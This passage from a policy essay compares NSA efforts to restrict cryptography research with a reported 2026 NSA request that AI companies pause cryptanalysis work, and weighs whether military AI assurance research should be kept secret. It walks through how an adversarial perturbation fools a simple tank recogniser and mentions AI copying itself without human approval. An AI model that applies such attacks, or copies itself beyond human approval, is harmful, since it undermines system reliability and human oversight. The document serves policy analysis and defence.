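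The replacement for DES is stronger evidence. In 1997 the successor to the National Bureau of Standards invited anyone to submit a cipher and to attack the other entries. It chose a Belgian design in 2000, and in 2003 the government approved that design for Top Secret information. The NSA did its own tests first, so public testing did not replace secret testing. But the government was now willing to protect its most important secrets with a cipher that foreigners had designed and every rival could study.

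Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he had the decision again, he would worry less about damage to the NSA's interception and ask how quickly researchers could produce systems to protect private companies as well as the government. He pointed to the theft of part of the F-35 fighter's design, which he blamed on weak encryption and computer security outside government. Better ciphers alone might not have prevented that theft, since an intruder can often steal files from a computer that has already decrypted them.

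Hellman had regrets as well, although events had largely supported him. He said that during the fights over his papers and DES he stopped trying to work out what was right and followed his ego, believing he would never have more influence. He realised this while watching a documentary about the scientists who kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. They had decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it, and he thought he had done the same.

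By 1981 Hellman was already somewhat more willing to cooperate with the NSA. Johnson writes that he voted for the voluntary review of papers and was one of the first to apply for the agency's new research grants. Looking back, Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would still have done most of what he did. But he was troubled that he had made the decision in a way that could have led him to publish something as dangerous as a nuclear weapon.

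## The 2026 request that AI companies pause cryptography research

In 2026 the NSA again asked researchers to hold back work on cryptography. This time the researchers worked for AI companies and had found weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet.

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in ciphers while testing unreleased models (Anthropic 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected ciphers or published their methods, and it is unclear whether they found the same weaknesses.

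In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that private talks had been going on since the summer and that Google was involved to a lesser extent. By his account, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. That fits the joint statement, because an attack can be much faster than anyone expected and still require too much computing power to carry out.

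### The government's warning of 2 December

Three days before the companies' joint statement, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

On the same day, the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which hold the government's most sensitive information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Mathematicians designed these newer methods to withstand a future quantum computer, which could break many of today's ciphers. President Trump had already signed an order in June to speed up the change. The NSA also had a 1 January deadline under its own list of approved replacements, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant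 encryption* (Otto, 2026).

The two announcements sound inconsistent, but the NSA gave a reason for hurrying in its press release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they have the means. A message that has to stay secret for ten years needs a cipher that will last ten years, even if nobody can break the current one today.

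Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and five other technology companies backed the faster switch. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

Some of the public alarm came from confusing two sets of results. On 30 November Anthropic had published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) reports that outside cryptographers found those papers interesting but no threat to any cryptography in use. The government's warning concerned the unpublished findings, which the companies say are unrelated to the papers.

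### The evidence for a pause

Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement or mention that anyone had asked for one. The reports of a pause rest on anonymous sources, and they differ in how far they go:

- **The New York Times, 3 December.** The NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in recent weeks to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarised the story and added that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied it.
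- **Axios, 6 December.** The administration had asked the companies to pause, but VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had.
- **Reuters, 6 December.** Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. This story, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two people familiar with the matter. They said that Google's research had come almost to a standstill in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

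The companies have acknowledged taking narrower steps than a pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If strict enough, those safeguards could have much the same effect as a pause, since the researchers made their discoveries with internal models.

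Some kind of pause probably happened. Three news organisations reported the request, and OpenAI did not deny it when Reuters asked, but only pointed to the joint statement. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to confirming the NSA's role. He said the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when". Nobody has said publicly whether the pause covers all cryptography research or only attempts to break ciphers.

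### Clearances and a first look

The NSA may also want longer-lasting rules. According to Reuters, it has shown the companies proposals that include three restrictions:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from codebreaking research that used AI.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in ciphers.

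Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. If the government made them compulsory, a company could challenge them as a prior restraint, though the courts never settled how far that doctrine protects cryptography.

Private employees often need clearances for secret government work, but the government has rarely required them for theoretical science. The AI companies also employ many foreign experts. One of the Reuters sources said that some non-American cryptographers might be barred from seeing their own work if the government classified it. The 1987 secrecy order on the Israeli identification scheme similarly applied to work by foreign researchers.

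The limit on customers could affect the most people. A designer has to try to break a new cipher to find out whether it is safe, and may ask an AI model the same questions an attacker would. A company that blocked all such questions would also block the people who build defences.

### China, and the case against slowing down

Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, according to VandeHei. In the 1970s the NSA worried mainly that foreigners would read published papers. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published these findings, so reviewing papers would not prevent theft. A pause would help because the companies would not be finding new attacks that a spy could steal. Limiting the work to a small team with clearances would also help, because fewer people could leak the findings.

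The pause works only if China cannot find the same weaknesses itself. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones.

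That comparison is rough. A Chinese company whose models caught up would still have to look for the weaknesses, and might look in the wrong place or lack the computing power. But the American government has now told everyone that there are weaknesses to find. A Chinese mathematician in 2026 could learn this from a press release, whereas the physicist G. N. Flyorov had to infer the American bomb project in 1942 from a gap in the journals. The government could hardly avoid the disclosure, since it wanted people to replace their ciphers and had to give them a reason.

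Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, wants dangerous discoveries disclosed carefully but does not want research to slow down. She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She thinks responsible handling of a dangerous discovery is essential, particularly when people need time to assess it and repair affected systems. But she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories, and that ciphers become trustworthy by surviving attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though public testing did improve ciphers much as she describes.

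In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument and wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their statement fits a little awkwardly with Altman's remark that the government should decide. He could consistently hold both views if he thinks that a pause would be a mistake but that the government has the right to impose one. Others object too. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry heavyweights and independent experts insist that controls on research would harm national security.

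Goldwasser's position does not fully deal with theft, because a company that finds an attack has created something worth stealing, however careful it is about publication. But a pause on all cryptography research would come at a bad time. Governments and businesses are about to move their most important systems to new ciphers, and they would much rather learn of a flaw in them before the move than after it. A pause limited to attacks on the old ciphers would do less damage, since their users already know they have to replace them.

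### Compared with the voluntary review of 1981

In 1981 the NSA had to persuade a few dozen researchers, most of whom wanted to publish. In 2026 it could reach much of the important American work by talking to three companies, which have more to lose by refusing. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next product is in much the same position as Xerox was in 1989 over Ralph Merkle's cipher paper.

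So the request may be legally voluntary but still hard to refuse. It also goes further than the 1981 scheme, which covered only finished papers. A pause stops the work before there is a result, so nobody can weigh the danger of a particular discovery against its value. The academics also had deadlines, such as the 60 days in Leonard Adleman's grant, but none of the reports gives an end date for the 2026 pause.

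The NSA has a better argument for secrecy this time, though, because the 2026 findings are about breaking ciphers, whereas much of what worried it in the 1970s was the design of strong ones. If the companies published an attack, criminals and spies could use it immediately, while banks and hospitals would be vulnerable until they replaced their systems. Even Goldwasser does not argue for publishing immediately.

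The NSA's interests have also shifted. In 1979 its director worried that foreign targets would improve their codes. In 2026 the agency publicly urged a move to better ciphers, even though foreign ministries can follow the same advice. This suggests it thought the United States had more to lose from weak ciphers than the NSA had to gain from reading other countries' messages. But a rule giving the agency a first look at every new attack would also let its codebreakers use the attack before their targets knew about it.

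Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. He has no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. He argues that if the NSA did know and kept quiet in order to exploit them, it made a rushed and expensive migration necessary. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to help decide whether to disclose such weaknesses. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the procedure is biased towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of ciphers.

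The appeal committee in the 1981 scheme partly addressed this problem, but nobody has reported a similar body for the AI companies. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. That is a good reason to involve it, but it makes an independent check harder to arrange. As Soghoian understands it, outside experts who have been briefed are sworn to secrecy, and they could lose their access if they spoke. A committee that included some of them could at least tell the companies whether the NSA's reasons were sound.

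In 2026 the government can also offer a ready replacement for the weak ciphers, which it could not do in 1981. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards, published the first post-quantum standards in 2024. According to *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026), governments had set deadlines running to 2035 for the switch. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the new standards rest on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. Both companies now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

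This gives secrecy a clear purpose, which is to keep the attacks private while people change their ciphers. It also suggests that secrecy could end after the switch, although messages that adversaries have already recorded would still be at risk. The NSA could not have offered the academics of 1981 a similar end date, because it wanted some foreign governments to keep using weak ciphers indefinitely.

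Secrecy makes the switch harder because administrators who do not know which ciphers are weak cannot tell which to replace first. Soghoian also worries that panic will push organisations into upgrades without enough planning or testing, which could take important systems down. NIST's statement of 3 December gave little help because it named no algorithms. The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*, and at least one specialist then used it to guess what the companies had found. The NSA had the same difficulty, that specific advice can hint at what is being kept secret, when Martin Hellman asked it which topics to avoid.

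## Open research on AI assurance and what a rival military could take from it

The NSA's argument for restricting cryptography research could also apply to research on whether AI systems work. A military that can tell when its AI is reliable can depend on it in war, so a government might want to keep methods for assessing reliability from a rival.

Those methods make up AI assurance. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance for the Pentagon as grounds for "sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. That confidence must last for the system's whole life, but it covers only the system's intended uses. Assurance therefore requires a system to be effective as well as safe, so a drone that was safe because it never attacked anything could not be assured for combat.

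### What a commander needs to know about a drone

Suppose a reconnaissance drone carries a program that marks tanks in its video. The developer reports that it finds 95 percent of tanks and wrongly marks 2 percent of other vehicles. If the drone flies over 10,000 vehicles and 100 of them are tanks, the program will mark 95 tanks and 198 other vehicles, so about two thirds of the vehicles it marks will not be tanks. A commander who knows this can have someone check each marked vehicle before firing, but one who has heard only the 95 percent figure might fire without checking.

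The error rates also change with the surroundings. A recogniser trained on pictures of a desert may fail in snow, and *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that military AI may do well in development and then meet unfamiliar data in a real conflict. A camera may wear out, or the developer may retrain the program, so last year's test results may no longer apply. The enemy will also try to fool the recogniser. A commander would want it to flag doubtful images for a person to check, and *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) treats such warnings as part of reliability.

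*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026), a paper on defences against drones, calls it "cognitively impossible" for a commander to judge in real time how machine learning is performing. Commanders in battle therefore have to rely on earlier tests, and developers can make the results look better than they should by adjusting how they measure accuracy.

Thorough testing also requires many images. To be 95 percent confident that the recogniser fails on fewer than one image in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 representative images without a single failure. They need 3,000 more each for snow and smoke, and they may have to start again whenever the developer changes the program. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer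 feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes to an input can change the output.

### Attacks, defences and guidance

Published research on assurance includes attacks, defences and guidance on testing, and each has a counterpart in cryptography.

**Attacks that make a model fail correspond to cryptanalysis.** An attacker can deliberately exploit a model's sensitivity to small changes. This is how it works on a very simple recogniser:

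1. The recogniser divides a picture into 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of +1 or −1, which it learned in training, and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it marks a tank.
2. A picture of a tank has a total of 50.
3. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every +1 pixel by 0.01 and brightens every −1 pixel by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by 0.01, so 10,000 changes lower it by 100.
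4. The total is now −50, and the recogniser no longer marks a tank. A person would see no difference, because no pixel has changed by more than one percent of the full range.

Modern recognisers use many layers of such sums, but an attacker can still calculate which way to nudge each pixel. On a battlefield, the attacker usually can't edit the drone's video, so they would have to put a specially designed patch or paint pattern on the tank.

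The US government could object to a paper like this for the same reasons the NSA objected to published codebreaking. If American forces planned to fool Chinese recognisers, Chinese engineers could learn of the weakness from the paper and fix it. Other people could also learn how to exploit the same weakness in American drones, if the drones had it.

**Methods that make models robust correspond to cipher design.** In the example, the tank's total of 50 was a safety margin. An attacker who can change each pixel by less than 0.005 can't lower the total by 50, so the recogniser is certain to keep marking the tank. Designers can try to widen the margin, for example by training the recogniser on correctly labelled altered pictures.

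Such a guarantee is much harder to prove for a large model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), call the existing methods "severely underdeveloped" for language models and complex autonomous agents. Any method that did work would protect a Chinese drone as well as an American one. The NSA had the same difficulty with good ciphers, which foreign governments could also use.

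**Guidance on testing and certification corresponds to public standards such as DES.** It sets out what engineers should test and what evidence they need. The Pentagon's guidebook covers how to test training data, models and complete systems, and has no limit on its distribution. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues also passed the Pentagon's prepublication review. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (August 2026) covers AI agents that help commanders direct operations. These agents' behaviour is harder to specify in advance than an image recogniser's.

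### The case for restricting assurance research

Chinese defence experts describe trust as an obstacle to using military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by military officers, defence engineers and academics. The Chinese writers worried that AI systems were unpredictable, hard to explain and easy to fool with altered inputs. They also thought the People's Liberation Army (PLA) lacked combat data, since China had not fought a war in over four decades. Many feared that the PLA was behind the American military in fielding AI and, according to CSET, they seemed worried about the PLA's weak standards and testing.

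If distrust is keeping Chinese systems out of service, open research on assurance could remove that obstacle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* quotes an analyst named Baughman, who thinks the PLA wants to be the first to use generative AI widely on the battlefield but will not do so "until they can fully trust the technology". Chinese companies can already build capable image recognisers, so a paper on how to show that one is reliable might help the PLA more than another on how to build one.

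Published research would also save the PLA time. American engineers may spend years finding out which tests mislead and which defences fail, and the PLA can read the results in a published paper. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for help with targeting, and many others were for ways to detect American ships and submarines. Most had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and the PLA seemed to want bids from companies outside the traditional defence industry. A small company with three months to deliver has little time to invent its own testing methods, so it would probably use published ones.

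Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which can improve both safety and performance. Tests can also help developers make AI more capable, because a developer who can measure an ability can set a target for improving it.

The restriction could be useful even if it were temporary. If a war came within two years, a two-year delay would have been enough, and a government cannot take back a published paper.

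The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has attacked open research more broadly, arguing that even "fundamental" research can help China's military if it stays open. Its report *Fox in the Henhouse* counted about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved Chinese collaborators. Just over half involved institutions affiliated with China's defence research and industry.

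But the committee's main examples involve Americans and Chinese working together, in one case for 12 years. The 1982 National Academies panel also worried more about long visits than about journals. This evidence is a much stronger argument for vetting research partners than for blocking publication of assurance papers.

### The case for publishing it

The American military has much the same problem as the PLA. Kapusta and colleagues write that many potential uses of AI have been slow to spread, partly because of uncertainty about testing and assurance. Papers that would help Chinese engineers would help American ones too. Secrecy would keep those papers from many of the people who build American systems, since a contractor's engineers may not have clearances. Makers of self-driving cars and medical devices also need ways to show that their AI is safe.

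Outsiders can also find mistakes that official testers miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe how a dangerous robot could pass all its tests. Security testers might look for ordinary software flaws without trying altered images, while a safety board checks the mechanical parts without considering what the robot could do if an image fooled its camera. Both groups approve the robot, and neither notices that a patch on a wall could make it move unsafely. An outside researcher who publishes such an attack exposes the gap before an enemy uses it. People came to trust a cipher because it had survived public attacks, and a commander has similar reasons to doubt a drone that only its maker has tested.

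Better assurance in China could make Americans safer too. According to CSET, the Chinese writers feared that unreliable AI might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack their own side. If a poorly tested Chinese drone mistook an American patrol for an attack, both countries could suffer. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States keep talking to China about AI that supports military decisions, which could help establish minimum technical standards.

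In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides gained from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive weapons information. Unlike a permissive action link, a better image recogniser also makes a weapon more accurate, because it finds more of the tanks its owner wants to destroy as well as mistaking fewer buses for tanks.

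The effect of withholding assurance research therefore depends on whether the PLA would use AI that it does not trust. If it waits, as Baughman expects, withholding the research could delay dangerous weapons. If it uses the AI anyway, the United States gains little time and the weapons are more prone to accidents.

The misgivings in the Chinese articles suggest that the PLA is cautious, but those articles are four to six years old. Its requests for bids suggest that it is eager to experiment quickly. The PLA could be eager to experiment with a system, though, and still be cautious about relying on it in combat.

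### How writers on AI have used the precedent

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text. It held back the larger versions, planning to release them in stages, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. GPT-2 is weak by the standards of 2026, but the disagreement was much like the earlier one over publishing cryptography research.

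Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought both sides had borrowed too much from computer security. Security researchers usually warn a flawed program's maker before publishing, which works because the maker can often write a fix in weeks and send it out automatically. AI misuse can be harder to fix. For instance, no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They named cryptography among the fields that were already more cautious.

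Shevlane and Dafoe also suggested that a paper most helps people who are skilled enough to apply its idea but could not have discovered it themselves. China's best laboratories may not need many American papers, but the small companies bidding for PLA contracts could fit this description well. However, Shevlane and Dafoe mainly considered deliberate misuse and left out military instability and the wider benefits of science, so their conclusion does not settle whether to restrict assurance research.

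The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed, ranked the ways the US government might influence AI for national security reasons, from most to least likely. Research funding came first, export controls third, secrecy orders sixth and screening before publication seventh. The NSA had tried some form of all four in cryptography.

*Restricting Dangerous Research*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, looks to past limits on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research for lessons about AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying a possible agreement to halt work on superintelligent AI. One is review before publication, and Scher cites the Invention Secrecy Act and nuclear secrecy as precedents for it.

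Both are mainly concerned with research that makes AI more powerful, which Scher wants to stop everywhere. A government that restricted assurance research would instead be trying to stop a rival from making its AI work properly. Either plan would be hard to enforce. Scher cites an estimate that about half the new methods behind two leading models of 2024 took fewer than eight advanced chips to develop, which is too few for anyone to detect reliably. A reviewer would often have to rely on researchers to submit their work voluntarily, as the NSA did in 1981.

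*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) is closer to assurance because it concerns AI that finds security flaws, which is useful to defenders as well as attackers. It suggests that before anyone publishes a new model, review boards could judge the risk of it spreading to the wrong people. It also reports the criticism that existing export rules on hacking software hinder researchers from sharing vulnerabilities across borders.

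Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rivals might cooperate on AI safety. They judged that agreed protocols and methods of verifying claims about AI are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows, while some evaluations reveal how to get the best performance from a model on dangerous tasks. Publishing a paper is less risky than the joint work they considered, because it gives the rival no access to American computers and so less opportunity for sabotage. Their comparison suggests that general guidance on testing would be among the safer kinds of assurance research to publish, and that tests of dangerous abilities need more care.

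### What American export rules allow now

The Commerce Department's export rules mostly do not restrict published research, in line with President Reagan's 1985 directive. The rules treat published information and fundamental research as separate categories, according to Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information*, although sanctions or a sponsor's conditions may still apply. The exclusion for fundamental research covers resulting technology and software that the researchers intend to publish, according to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), researchers lose this exclusion if they accept restrictions for either commercial or national security reasons.

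A university researcher can usually publish, without a licence, a general method for making image recognisers robust. ITAR still covers technical data and instruction about weapons, so an engineer who privately helped a foreign army test such a recogniser on a particular military drone would probably need a licence. This is close to the distinction the court drew in *Edler* between general knowledge and help with specific arms.

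The government has recently paid more attention to researchers' partners. According to a summary by the Association of American Universities (AAU), a defence law for 2025 bars Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with certain listed institutions. In *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown sees signs that the government may narrow the protection for fundamental research when a project or partner looks especially risky.

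None of these rules is specific to AI assurance, though the Pentagon reviews some work by its own staff and contractors before publication. China has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic papers, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. That restriction covers far more than assurance research, and makes it harder for American researchers to learn from Chinese work in return.

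## Where the comparison between cryptography and AI assurance fails

A government that restricted AI assurance research to slow down a rival's military would be applying the NSA's approach to cryptography in a very different field. A rival gains different things from AI assurance papers than from cryptography papers, far more people write them, and many of their writers work for the rival or for private companies. Most of these differences favour publication.

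### A safer rival can be an advantage

The NSA wanted its targets' ciphers to stay weak because each weakness gave it a chance to read their messages. Governments have more mixed interests in how well a rival's weapons work. The United States would want a Chinese drone to miss American warships in a war, but not to mistake a fishing boat for a warship in peacetime and sink it.

The United States had a similar mix of interests with nuclear weapons. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to buy locks for all the nuclear weapons that the United States had sent, or would send, to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The locks were early permissive action links. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the United States also shared the basic designs of these links with the Soviet Union.

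Sharing the locks made sense because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful or accurate. If a Soviet officer could not fire a weapon on his own authority, Americans were safer and the Soviet leadership lost nothing it wanted to keep.

Some assurance research resembles the locks. One example is a method that prevents accidents by making a drone hold its fire until a person confirms the target, which doesn't help the drone find more ships. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share a technique that reliably stopped AI from copying and improving itself without human approval, if the technique lowered global risk and revealed nothing sensitive. But research that makes a recogniser more accurate would help a drone both avoid hitting the fishing boat and sink the warship.

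Even a lock can have military effects, because a government that trusts its locks may be willing to station weapons in more places. Kennedy's order included weapons still "to be dispersed". Similarly, a good fail-safe might persuade the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to use drones it would otherwise have kept in storage. So the benefit of making a rival safer is a strong argument for publishing research that only prevents accidents, but a weaker one for research that also makes weapons more effective.

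### Assurance takes more than a paper

A programmer with Ralph Merkle's paper needed only a computer to use his cipher. A PLA engineer with a paper on testing tank recognisers still needs thousands of pictures of the right tanks, taken in the right weather with the right camera, as well as somewhere to fly the drone and colleagues who can work out whether errors come from the recogniser or a dirty lens. The Chinese defence experts whose articles CSET studied thought the PLA lacked combat data, which an American paper on testing methods would not supply.

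Published work on AI safety may also provide less assurance than its vocabulary suggests. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that military systems still depend on long-established safety engineering, and that AI researchers have borrowed its terms while weakening their meaning. One example is the "safety case", traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the criticism is right, a rival could copy the methods in many of these papers and still not know whether its drones were fit for combat. But the papers would also be less useful to American engineers, so publishing them would have less benefit as well as do less harm.

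There are exceptions. If researchers publish a new training method with its code, an engineer can download it and run it on pictures the PLA already has, much like copying a cipher. China also has test sites and skilled engineers, so a paper might provide the one thing a good Chinese laboratory lacks.

On the whole, this difference is a reason to be more open about papers and more careful with everything else. For example, it would be more useful to guard American pictures of Chinese tanks, taken from a drone in bad weather, than a paper on how many such pictures to collect.

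### Nobody is in the NSA's position to judge the papers

When the voluntary review began, a few dozen cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013. At least 7.3 percent of the 2024 publications, or about 18,800, had an author at an American institution. The true number is probably higher, because the database gave no country for 39 percent of the publications.

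Only some of these papers concern assurance, and the survey does not show how many because its main topics include computer vision and robotics rather than assurance. A reviewer would have to decide which research counts as assurance, much as the NSA would have had to decide which number theory counted as cryptography.

A government could afford to review all 18,800 papers each year. Half a day per paper would add up to 9,400 working days, enough work for about 43 full-time reviewers.

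The government would have much more trouble finding people who could judge the security impact of an AI paper than of a cryptography paper. The NSA used codes every day and knew which ciphers foreign governments relied on. To judge a paper on fooling image recognisers, a reviewer would have to know how Chinese recognisers work, whether American ones have the same flaw, and how quickly each side could fix it. Intelligence officers might know something about the Chinese systems, the Pentagon's testers about the American ones, and a company's engineers about the fix. The NSA can test leading AI models, but that does not make it an expert on drones, cars and medical devices. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that outside cryptography the government would find it "far more difficult" to evaluate the security impact of any single paper.

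The 1982 National Academies panel under Dale Corson wanted the government to set up a central group of scientific experts, perhaps through the White House science office, to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of openness. Such a group could give sensible advice on a whole field but would struggle to rule on thousands of papers.

A voluntary scheme for AI would also have to persuade many more people. In 1981 most cryptographers knew one another, and the NSA's director could telephone the ones who worried him. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference in the Stanford HAI survey, had about 26,000 attendees in 2025.

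All this supports more openness in practice, but it does not show that the papers are harmless. A government with good reason to fear one narrow line of research could still review the projects it funds in that area.

### Restriction could cost the United States Chinese research

In 1982 more scientific information flowed from the United States to the Soviet Union than the other way. But the National Academies noted that American openness still gave the United States access to Soviet science in many key areas.

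The United States has much more to lose from a break with China. According to Stanford HAI, Chinese institutions contributed to 17.8 percent of AI publications in 2024 and received 20.6 percent of citations, while American institutions received 12.6 percent of citations. Of that year's 100 most-cited papers, 46 had American authors and 41 had Chinese authors, counting any joint papers for both countries. In 2021 the figures were 64 and 33.

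Chinese laboratories have also produced ideas that American engineers depend on. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with greatly advancing the field. An image recogniser passes a picture through a series of layers, and recognisers with very many layers used to be hard to train. A residual network adds the input of a group of layers to their output, so those layers have to learn only a correction. If the input is 5 and the result should be 5.2, they need to learn only the 0.2. Many image recognisers now use this idea, probably including some American military ones. An American company owned the laboratory, so the United States might have benefited anyway, but it would be unwise to count on that with every Chinese discovery.

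The balance may be different in assurance. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*, an article in the investors' newsletter ciw.news, reports that American institutions had the most papers on "responsible AI" accepted between 2019 and 2025, although Chinese output jumped in 2025. The category includes work on bias and governance as well as on making systems reliable, so it is only a rough measure of assurance research. If the United States does lead, it would lose less than China from a halt to publishing in both countries, but it would still lose research partners. China has been the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

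The United States would lose Chinese papers only if China responded by publishing less, or if Chinese researchers stopped working with Americans. China has already limited foreign access to its largest database of papers, so some of the loss may come whatever the United States does. But a quarter of Chinese AI publications come from government institutions, which Beijing could easily tell to stop publishing. The amount of research China does is a reason for more openness. It also gives China a good chance of finding a withheld result for itself, as Stanford's researchers did with one that GCHQ had kept secret.

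### Companies already keep many results secret

Companies produced over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's summary of its survey. They no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training time for several of the largest models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Almost all the leading developers publish scores on capability tests, but Stanford HAI found that few publish results on tests of responsible AI. Companies also produced fewer of the 100 most-cited papers, with six in 2024 compared with 19 in 2022.

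Corporate secrecy about research is not entirely new, since IBM kept a method of attacking ciphers secret in the 1970s. But Diffie, Hellman and the inventors of RSA worked at universities and wanted to publish. With AI, there may be nobody planning to publish the results a government fears most. If a government does want results withheld, it can also reach much of the important work by calling a few companies, as one reportedly did over cryptography in 2026.

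A government that wants more secrecy can therefore get it more easily than in 1981, but restricting universities would now add less to that secrecy and do more damage. When a company does not publish how often its system fails, university research may be the only outside check on its claims, and a general deciding whether to buy the system needs that check as much as anyone. This is a reason to leave university research open. The government may also need to ask what companies should have to disclose. The Corson panel did not try to answer that question because its recommendations were about universities.

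### How far published attacks resemble cryptanalysis

Someone who favours restrictions could accept all of this and still want to restrict research on attacks. A paper on fooling a recogniser explains how to break a system, and the NSA always had a better case for keeping codebreaking secret than for keeping good ciphers secret. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military AI will have the same weaknesses as any other AI. If so, a student's method for fooling a commercial recogniser may also work for hiding a tank from a military one.

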